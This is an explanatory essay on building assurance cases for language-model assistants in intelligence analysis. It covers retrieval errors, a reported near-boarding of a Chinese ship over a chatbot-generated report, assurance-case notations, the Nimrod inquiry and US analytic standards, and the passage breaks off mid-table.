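# Assurance cases for language models used in intelligence analysis

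## How language models are used in intelligence analysis, and what can go wrong

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into written judgements for decision-makers such as ministers, diplomats and military commanders. The information comes from intercepted communications (signals intelligence), human agents, satellite images and open sources such as news reports, company registers and ship-tracking data. Because there is far more of it than analysts can read, intelligence agencies have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense reports and help draft judgements.

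An agency that relies on such a model needs grounds for doing so, and it can set them out in an assurance case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author writes down what must be true of the system and attaches the evidence, so that whoever must approve the system can see what the approval depends on.

### From collected reports to a decision

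Collectors produce raw reports, such as the transcript of a phone call, an agent's account of a meeting or a port's list of arrivals. An analyst who covers the subject searches the databases, reads what looks relevant, weighs the sources against each other and drafts an analytic product, which is a written report or assessment for people who will act on it. Colleagues and supervisors normally review the draft before it goes to those readers. The readers seldom have time to check the raw reports, and often lack access to them, so they can't easily tell if the analyst misread one.

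Analysts summarise what reports say and assess what is probably true and what follows from it, and these two kinds of work are easy to confuse. Suppose three reports mention a container of ring magnets aboard a ship. An analyst who writes that three reports list ring magnets in the cargo is summarising. An analyst who writes that the magnets are probably for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, is assessing. An editor can check the summary by opening the three reports, but could confirm every quotation behind the assessment and still not know whether it is right, because the purpose of the magnets may come to light months later or never. A good record at summarising is therefore weak evidence that a model assesses well.

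In practice the two overlap. If a report contains an informant's claim that the container holds magnets, and the writer puts only "the container holds magnets" in the draft, the writer has presented the claim as fact by leaving out a few words. Summarizing also requires a view of what matters, because a one-page summary of forty reports omits nearly everything in them.

A language model does both tasks by the same mechanism. It computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, based on all the text in its input so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. These probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, and further training adjusts them so that the output makes a useful answer. The model has no access to an agency's files on its own, so developers pair it with document search, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented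 generation. When an analyst types a question, a search program looks through the agency's reports for passages that match it in wording or meaning, and copies the best matches into the model's input together with the question and some standing instructions. The model generates an answer from that input. Newer systems repeat this process several times, with further searches and intermediate reasoning, before producing the final text.

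Errors can enter at each step. The search may miss the one report that contradicts the others. The model may garble a retrieved passage, or fill a gap with something plausible from its training. It generates text word by word without marking which sentences rest on a retrieved passage, and the unsupported ones read just as fluently. It generates references to sources the same way, unless the developers have added separate software to supply or check them.

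### What agencies have disclosed

Most use of language models in intelligence analysis is secret, and the public record consists largely of speeches and press reports. An early exception was Osiris, a tool built by the CIA. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it when Fortune (2024) described it. Osiris wrote annotated summaries of unclassified material that anyone could find or buy, and had a chatbot for follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but also prone to bias and to making things up. The models have improved greatly since then, and the agency has expanded its plans for using them.

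In a speech at a Special Competitive Studies Project event on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis said the agency also intends to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic software. They would pick out trends for analysts to look at, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the professional rules for analytic products. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. Within a decade, according to the article, officers would manage teams of AI agents.

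The promise about thinking is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks. A key judgement is the part of a product that gives the assessment, and it is the sentence a busy reader remembers. Whoever writes the first version decides which possibility comes first, how strong the wording is, and which alternatives go unmentioned. The analyst can change any of this, but starts from it. If the model that writes the draft also does the planned comparison with tradecraft standards, it may tend to miss the same mistakes it tends to make in drafting.

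Press accounts do not establish whether a person worked on the CIA's first AI-generated report, so it is unclear how far the report departed from older practice. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the work of AI with no human involvement. Defense One's account of the speech says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, which would also fit a machine draft that an analyst then checked and corrected. If an analyst reviews the model's drafts, an assurance case has to show what that analyst can be expected to catch. Without such a review, the model's error rate is the error rate of the finished product. Neither account gives the report's subject, its readers or the tests it passed.

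Britain offers an older point of comparison. Semafor notes that MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but gives no details. *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, a paper from the GPT-4 period by the technology trade association techUK, is fuller. It lists five promising uses: everyday office help, writing and securing software, drafting intelligence reports, searching large collections for facts and how they change, and analysing text, including summarising it. On drafting, the paper compares the model to an extremely junior analyst whose work needs supervision and heavy revision. It considered it unlikely that anyone would trust a model with finished reports for the foreseeable future, a forecast that was soon out of date. Its warning that users may mistake a convincing falsehood for the truth unless their knowledge exceeds the tool's has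 held up better. This warning applies to an analyst who asks for a summary to avoid reading forty documents, because that analyst doesn't know the documents well enough to spot errors.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the error came from a chatbot. CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources.

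Israel National News (2026), which retells CNN's account in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, traces the false report to an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for US special forces. The analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both open sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to put this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, then sent the report around the military.

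Four sources told CNN that the military began planning to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of the four described armed personnel preparing to board. One of those two, and one other source, said that military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

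Several outlets introduced errors when they repeated CNN's story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's account, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the problem. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the detail about the boarding party to all four sources, but CNN had it from two. The Jerusalem Post's error changes the meaning of the episode, because an analyst catching a false report before anyone acts on it would be a safeguard that worked, if late. In CNN's account, the analyst did not catch it, and officials did so only when aircraft were already flying. Summaries often go wrong in this way, taking every element from the original but changing how the elements relate to one another.

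Much about the episode remains unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where it was bound. The retellings do not name the ship. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. A former senior official told CNN that this may matter little, since the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the special forces command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with that of the anonymous sources.

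For an assurance case, the most important missing detail is how the error arose. One of CNN's sources spoke of a "hallucination", but that word covers several different faults. The model may have stated something that no document supported. It may have attributed another vessel's cargo to this one while merging open and secret material. The manifest may have listed an ordinary industrial part that also has a nuclear use, and the model may have chosen the alarming interpretation. That would be a failure of assessment, which a perfect summary would not have prevented. The analyst's question may also have already implied that the cargo was suspicious. Better document search might fix one of these faults but not the others.

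The second use of AI, putting findings into a standard layout, deserves as much attention as the first. It adds no facts, but readers take a familiar layout as a sign that the usual work has been done. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an article for the shipping news site gCaptain, observed that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. An agency that approved a model "for formatting only" would have approved this step.

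There is little evidence on how common such errors are. One source told CNN that hallucinations of this type had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since the tools began to spread, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also relays that comparable errors had happened before. Neither gives a count, and uneventful uses do not make the news, so the episode cannot be used to estimate an error rate. If CNN's sources are right, it does show that a wrong identification could get from a chat window to an operation about to launch without anyone along the way stopping it.

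The conditions that allowed this are fairly widespread. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to the technology. The Pentagon also has principles under which its AI must be traceable, reliable and governable, but less is in place to put them into practice in analysts' work. Schuler, citing CNN, describes a decentralised effort in which organisations use different systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the AI produces. With an assurance case, each organisation would at least have to write down which uses it had approved and why.

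### An assistant and forty shipping reports

A hypothetical assistant has a narrower job: helping an analyst on a maritime desk with forty reports about one cargo ship. The reports are port records, copies of manifests, ship-tracking summaries, a few intercepted messages, and news articles that partly copy from each other. Here, "assistant" means the whole system: the language model, the document search, the standing instructions and the screen on which the analyst reads the result. The analyst gives it the reports and asks what they contain about the ship's voyage and cargo, and whether the ship is carrying machine parts that fall under export controls.

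The assistant reads the forty reports and drafts one page. The page contains 25 factual statements, each citing one or more of the reports, and one judgement that the ship is likely (about 70 per cent) to be carrying controlled parts. The analyst reviews the page, edits it where that seems necessary, and sends it to an official who must decide whether to ask the next port to inspect the cargo.

The 25 statements are summary, and a colleague with the forty reports could check them all in an afternoon or two. The colleague might find a statement that none of the reports supports, a correct statement with a reference to the wrong report, or five references that all lead back to one rumour. The judgement is assessment, and the colleague cannot check its 70 per cent figure against any document. The figure might be a sound estimate, an unfounded number, or a reflection of what the analyst seemed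 to expect when typing the question.

How good the page has to be depends on the decision it supports. A needless inspection takes up some hours of a port's time and costs the shipowner some money. If a naval commander used the same page to justify an armed boarding, an argument that was good enough for the inspection would no longer be good enough.

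## How an assurance case is built and challenged

The decision determines how good the page has to be, so whoever writes an assurance case starts from the use and works back to the evidence. The method comes from engineering, where an assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

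### From the scope of use to the residual doubts

For the maritime desk, the scope of use might cover summarising up to forty English reports about one cargo ship to support decisions about port inspections. An analyst who covers shipping would review the summary before sending it. Supporting decisions about boarding the ship, or summarising reports in Farsi, would fall outside this scope and require a new case or an extension of the existing one.

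The next step is to write the top claim, which everything else in the case has to support. "The assistant is reliable" is too vague, because no finding could show it to be false. "Pages produced with the assistant are accurate enough to support advice on port inspections" is better, but "enough" still needs a limit. The agency can set a maximum error rate, or it can compare the pages with those its analysts write unaided. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the arguments in such cases, lists comparison as one type, alongside arguments from formal risk estimates and from compliance with standards. Comparison suits a desk that already writes such pages, since the agency already tolerates its analysts' mistakes, but it only works if the office has counted those mistakes.

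No single test can establish the top claim, so the author divides it into subclaims. One natural division follows the ways a page can mislead the official who reads it. The page may contain a statement that no report supports, credit a statement to the wrong source, lean towards what the analyst expected, or give a badly wrong likelihood. A further subclaim covers what the analyst's review will catch. The author then has to explain why the top claim must be true if all the subclaims are. This step is easy to skip, but it often exposes a gap. Here, a page could have none of these faults and still leave out the one report that the ship unloaded its cargo a week ago, so the author has to add a subclaim about omissions.

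Each subclaim then needs evidence. For the subclaim about unsupported statements, suppose the agency sets the limit at one in every 100 factual statements. At 25 statements to a page, that allows one unsupported statement every four pages on average, so whoever approves the assistant should be sure that rate is acceptable. A statement is unsupported if it has no working reference to any of the forty reports, or if it refers to a report that does not support it. Ordinary software can block pages with missing or broken references, and the log of its tests is evidence that it does. Analysts have to compare a sample of past pages with their sources to find out whether the reports support the statements.

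The author now looks for defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In an example from *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), the claim is that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be badly calibrated. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is an argument against the claim itself, such as a past page on which the assistant stated an informant's rumour as fact. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without contradicting it. For example, the analysts may have sampled only pages about well-documented ships, or the supplier may have replaced the model since the test.

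Some defeaters turn out to be wrong on inspection. Others lead to a repair, such as having the analysts sample harder cases or obliging the supplier by contract to announce model changes so that the agency can test again. The doubt that remains is called residual doubt. For example, some of the forty reports may be translations of intercepted calls, and the desk may have no one who can check them against the recordings. The approver can accept this doubt for a port inspection, in writing and by name. If the doubt is serious and no one can reduce it, the case has failed and the agency should not use the assistant for this purpose.

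### The same branch in two notations

Authors can write all this as prose, but the links between claims and evidence are hard to follow in a long document, so most draw the case as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used notation for this, according to Yu and colleagues. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is an alternative from the 1990s. The branch about unsupported statements is shown below in both notations.

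| Content of the branch | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| At most one factual statement in 100 lacks support in the reports it cites | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Up to forty English reports on one ship | Context | Part of the claim, or a note to it |
| Divide by the two ways a statement can lack support | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| There is no third way | Justification | Side claim |
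| Every statement has a working reference | Goal | Subclaim |
| At most one cited statement in 100 goes beyond its report | Goal | Subclaim |
| Test log of the reference checker; analysts' comparison of past pages | Solutions (circles) | Evidence |

In a GSN diagram, solid arrowheads run from a goal to whatever supports it, hollow ones connect it to its context, and a small diamond marks a goal that the author has not yet developed. The most important difference between GSN and CAE is how they connect evidence to claims. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to a test result. CAE puts an argument between the two to explain why a result on past pages is evidence about next month's. Authors still omit this argument. For example, Feakins and colleagues found a published CAE template for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in which evidence sits directly under the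 claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International tightened the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They restrict authors to five kinds of argument step: dividing a claim, making a vague claim precise, substituting one claim for an equivalent one, calculating a value, and drawing a claim from evidence. Each step must meet side conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the parent claim rather than just make it likely.

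In the branch above, for example, if the checker blocks every statement without a working reference, and at most one in 100 of the rest goes beyond its report, then at most one in 100 lacks support. If the author had instead allowed one in 100 for each kind of failure, the total could have reached two in 100 and the parent claim would not follow, even though the diagram would look just as reasonable.

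They also demand indefeasibility. In philosophy, a justified belief is indefeasible if no further truth would overturn the justification. No engineer can promise that, so developers have to search systematically for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case), record each one with their response, and leave no known doubt unaddressed. They can address a doubt by openly accepting it if it is small enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives in Assurance 2.0: the positive argument, the search for defeaters, and the doubts that remain.

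Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how small a doubt must be before it can be accepted, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, and they leave practitioners to set thresholds for each decision. That paper applied the method to a published case about cyber misuse, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. The case recorded a defeater against the evidence for this claim but left open whether to mitigate or accept it. Some practitioners instead count defeaters, writing 9|10 when they have resolved nine of ten. Trivial defeaters can easily inflate the count, and the unresolved defeater may be the important one.

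### Trusting the model or checking it from outside

An author who wants to claim that unsupported statements are rare can look for confidence in the model or in the checks around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call these the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. The dependability perspective comes from systems such as aircraft controls, where engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Nobody can run enough tests to confirm such a rate, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. No one understands a trained neural network that well. Someone who takes the dependability perspective therefore builds an argument that does not rely on the network and surrounds it with simpler components, called guards, that catch its failures. In automatic emergency braking,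 for example, a guard that uses radar and a few equations of motion stops the car regardless of the self-driving software's output. From the trustworthiness perspective, careful training, testing and restriction can justify some confidence in the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them, based on how much the argument relies on the learned component.

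The dependability view favours assistant outputs that something else can check. A software guard can confirm that each reference leads to one of the forty reports and that each quotation appears word for word in the report cited. It can also hold back a page until an analyst has opened the cited passages. None of this requires trust in the model. Checking whether a report supports a paraphrase is harder, because the guard has to interpret the meaning of both, and the only software that does this well is another language model. Self-driving cars have the same problem, because a guard that must recognise pedestrians also needs machine learning.

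A second model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose the first leaves four statements in 100 unsupported, or one per page. A checker that catches nine in ten of them leaves one for every ten pages, which is within the limit of one in 100. If the checker is closely related to the first model and both misinterpret the same ambiguous wording, it may miss half, which leaves one for every two pages and exceeds the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby note that diverse components generally improve reliability, but that it is hard to show by how much in a particular system.

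An agency taking the trustworthiness view would test the model on many past sets of reports, train it further on the desk's material, and count the results as evidence in the assurance case. The results stop being good evidence when the supplier changes the model or the reports change in character. The agency may still have little alternative to this approach for the written assessment, because no simple safeguard can verify an estimate such as "about 70 per cent".

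In a shorter paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider summarising a supplied text one of the safer uses, since the text leaves the model little opportunity to insert material from its training. They also argue that language models lack any model of the world and are "completely unpredictable". This is too strong, because it is hard to reconcile with what current models can do, and the paper itself allows that implicit models may emerge in training. But the argument for guards only requires that nobody can inspect a model and work out when it will fail.

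### Assurance cases for AI so far

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an overall structure for AI safety cases. It comes from the University of York, a long-standing centre of safety-case research. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical and social parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including effort in proportion to risk. The argument covers the whole system in its setting. For the maritime desk, that would include the analyst's workload and how the official understands the word "likely", which a test of the model does not cover.

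Work on assurance cases for frontier models has mostly concerned catastrophic risks. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues set out sixteen building-block arguments and rated each for practicality, strength and how well it would hold for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three. The UK government's AI Security Institute then published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

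Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, object that much of this work begins too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests before release are only part of the argument for their safety. An agency that buys a model can't change how the supplier trained it, but it controls the document search, the instructions, the screen and the analysts' training, and it can start its case while it can still change them.

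*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) examines what to ask of the supplier. For this study, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They propose that the supplier and agency together fill in a "system card", a structured document that serves as the assurance case. The card begins with a summary, then covers the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and requirements for later updates. The scheme also includes guidance on acceptable evidence, staff with the skills to review it, and contract clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose information.

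Powell and Oswald credited tree-shaped arguments of the kind described above with pushing suppliers to back up claims, but found them laborious to write, hard for outsiders to read and difficult to compare across products. A card with fixed headings is easier to write, read and compare. But it lets a supplier put a respectable test under "performance" without explaining why that test supports this use, so an agency would do well to ask for the explicit argument for at least the most important claims. Powell and Oswald also called for example cases to show how the scheme works in practice, and named language models in intelligence analysis as a possible subject.

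Two years later, Knack, Shute and Ashurst returned to the subject for the same institute in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026). According to techUK's summary of the same title, skills gaps, unclear guidance and barriers to sharing information still held assurance back.

### Misleading text and physical harm

An agency can't simply reuse an assurance case written for an aircraft or for a dangerous model. People notice when an aircraft catches fire, but an official who receives a false page may act on it and never find out, so a year without complaints is poor evidence that the pages were sound. The harm also depends on who reads the page, so the scope of use has to specify the decisions the pages will inform as well as the model's tasks.

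Many cases for frontier models are meant to show that a model *cannot* do something, such as help design a weapon. A weak model would pass that test, but it would fail the assistant's, because the assistant's case has to show that the model does something well. The assistant also has no safe state to fall back on, whereas a faulty train can stop. If the assistant withholds its page whenever it is unsure, it may delay a warning, and if it hedges every sentence, the page is useless to the official.

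Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone suffices only for everyday risks. Some errors in summaries are everyday risks in this sense, because they occur often enough to count in a few hundred pages. The agency can therefore measure their frequency by testing, which nobody can do for catastrophes. This advantage shrinks as the stakes rise, because a page that supports a boarding needs a much lower error rate and therefore much more evidence.

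### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft's safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had 30 years of service.

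The hazard that killed the Nimrod crew was on the list as number H73. BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence's project team later rated it "tolerable". A list of defeaters therefore protects people only if someone has to resolve each entry or take responsibility for accepting it. The paperwork may even have made things worse. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases had lulled people into a false sense of security, and described yards-long GSN diagrams whose complexity gave false comfort. Some of Powell and Oswald's interviewees reported that decision-makers in national security avoid the word "assurance" for a similar reason.

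Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended shorter ones, written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base had known that the aircraft's safety case existed. For the assistant, that means analysts from the maritime desk should help write the case and the supplier shouldn't write it alone. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry rejected risk cases. But the inquiry did lead to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm.

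The proposed change of name was meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. An author who has to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is. Gohar and Lutz cite the Nimrod as an example. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The usual response is to search for defeaters, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) even lists the authors' personal bias as one to look for. The search is less effective if the same people choose the defeaters, since they will tend to think of those they can answer. An outside reviewer who gains nothing from approval is a stronger remedy, but reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and with a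 long document they may end up checking the presentation.

There is little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Advocates of safety cases for AI cite their use in several dangerous industries, which shows that regulators find them useful but not that they reduce accidents. Their effect is hard to isolate because these industries also have inspectors, training and accident investigations, and serious accidents are too rare to compare easily. The best evidence from the Nimrod is the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, but this is one expert judgement about one aircraft. Defenders reply that building a case helps because people who must justify a division or answer a defeater notice things they would otherwise miss. An intelligence agency could test this more easily than an airline because its errors are frequent.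 It could have one team prepare an assistant with an assurance case and another without one, then count the mistakes in their pages.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

Writing and reviewing a case takes months of skilled work, and several groups have tried to use language models for some of it. Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman, surveyed 14 works on the idea in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). Seven proposed using models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate arguments into a formal language. Only eight studied whether the method works, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it does. Some researchers had tested a model's knowledge of notation, which it could have learnt from online manuals. Others had asked it to reproduce small examples from academic papers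 older than the model, so it may have seen the answers in training.

In an experiment, Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, claims from assurance cases for a drone battery and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had written and missed fewer than 15 per cent. It also suggested some that the analysts had overlooked, including an attack on the drone by birds. It tended to miss defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption, such as the assumption that the collider's system monitors the right signal.

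Models have improved enormously since then, and a current one would very probably do better. Yu and colleagues tested later models as reviewers and found them useful but still prone to making generic comments and inventing problems, and they too wanted human reviewers to stay involved. Better models do not resolve Graydon and Lehman's main objection, which is that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people do it. Thinking the argument through is both hard and valuable, and a fluent draft tempts the author to skip it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Bloomfield is more open to the change. He observed in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025) that the task is hard for people too, and he expects that engineers who must now justify using AI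 will one day have to justify not using it.

An agency could reasonably let a model, preferably one unrelated to the model in the assistant, propose extra defeaters for the maritime desk's case and have people decide what to do about them. Those people would still have to look for assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, the branch about unsupported statements depends on the assumption that the forty reports are the right ones.

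## Turning analytic standards into testable claims

The assumption that the forty reports are the right ones is easy to miss in a diagram, but American intelligence analysts have a written rule that analysis should draw on all the relevant information available. The rule is one of the professional standards that agencies use to train analysts and judge their work. An author who goes through these standards one by one will find claims that the assurance case needs, including some that a list of a language model's known faults would not suggest. Most of the standards are too loosely worded to test, so the author has to make each one more precise.

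### From two intelligence failures to nine standards

US intelligence agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they produced a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, and required it to make someone responsible for the quality of their finished products. ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and replaced it with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended slightly.

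Under ICD 203, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. In plain words, these tell analysts to:

1. describe how good their sources, data and methods are;
2. state how uncertain the main judgements are, and why;
3. keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgements;
4. consider other plausible explanations;
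5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge contrary evidence;
7. explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier products;
8. make the most accurate judgements the information allows, without avoiding the hard ones;
9. use maps, charts and other visuals where they help.

Some scholars doubt that such rules address what went wrong. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, review critics who blame policymakers and bureaucracy more than analysts. One of their examples is Curve Ball, the informant behind the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA about his credibility, and a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said. A rule about describing sources might have brought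 the warning to more readers, but it could not have made them act on it.

Britain reformed its system after the 2004 Butler review of British intelligence on the same Iraqi weapons. A Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office now sets standards and training for analysts across government. The British standards cover many of the same topics but attach slightly different percentages to words such as "likely", so an agency can't reuse one country's assurance case in the other without changes.

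### What ICD 505 requires of AI

ODNI wrote ICD 203 for human analysts, and the directive does not mention AI. The rules for AI are in ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Where the analytic standards are relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206, the directive on citing sources. They must keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also make their AI systems auditable, audit them periodically, and tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject what it produces.

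Several of these duties can be restated directly as claims. Traceability, for example, could become the claim that the desk can take any sentence from a page sent three months ago and recover the reports, instructions and model version behind it. An auditor can test this in an afternoon by picking ten old sentences and asking the desk to trace them. If the duty to tell recipients about AI use had been applied to the false report about the Chinese ship, officials would have known from the start that it came from a chatbot, though the label might not have made them doubt the contents.

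The directive also allows exceptions. An agency can omit the label for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. It can waive minimum risk-management practices if it reports the waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, normally within three days. Reporting a waiver does not reduce the risk, so the assurance case should list each waiver as a residual doubt.

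A broader exemption covers AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it on the same terms as everyone else, has not modified it, and follows other applicable laws and policies. Only the directive's provisions on a risk-management framework apply to such tools. The maritime assistant would not qualify, because the agency has built its own document search around the model. But suppose an analyst asks a free chatbot about the owner of a shipping company, using only public information, and pastes the answer into the page. The page still has to meet ICD 203, but ICD 505's rules on traceability, audits and labels don't cover the chatbot. The scope of use should therefore state whether text from outside tools may enter the page.

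A later technical amendment to ICD 505 addressed the repeal of an executive order on diversity and left this exemption in place. A bigger change came in June 2026, when President Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster, to assure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable, and to preserve clear lines of accountability. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026) reports that it also rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. ICD 505 takes the minimum content of its risk-management framework from that older memorandum, so the one part of ICD 505 that still applied to free public tools now relies on a rescinded document. The effect on the rest of ICD 505 is less clear.

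More changes are likely. ODNI was already working on a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, mainly for cybersecurity and other technical work, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). An assurance case that relies on ICD 505 should record the version it used, and the agency should reopen the case when the rules change.

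### The nine standards as claims

An author can turn a standard into a claim by asking what would be wrong with a page that failed to meet it. McMahon (2024), a senior US government analyst, does something similar for the third and fourth standards in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" has replaced the team's observations with a conclusion. To meet the third standard, it would have to give the observations, cite the team's report, and present evasion as an inference with a stated basis. A tool on the maritime desk would make the same mistake if it wrote that a ship "hid its movements" when the reports mention only a six-hour gap in its tracking signal.

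The table does this for all nine standards, using the page about the cargo ship.

| Standard | Claim about the assistant | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Each statement cites the report behind it, and the page describes how reliable the main sources are | Analysts compare past pages with the reports | Five citations lead back to one rumour |
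| 2. Uncertainty | Each judgement has a likelihood and the reasons for doubt | Analysts read a sample of pages and check the reasons against the reports | The likelihood stays at 70 per cent after testers remove the most important reports |
| 3. Facts and judgements | No inference appears as a reported fact | Analysts label each sentence themselves and compare labels with the page | "The container holds magnets", when only an informant said so |
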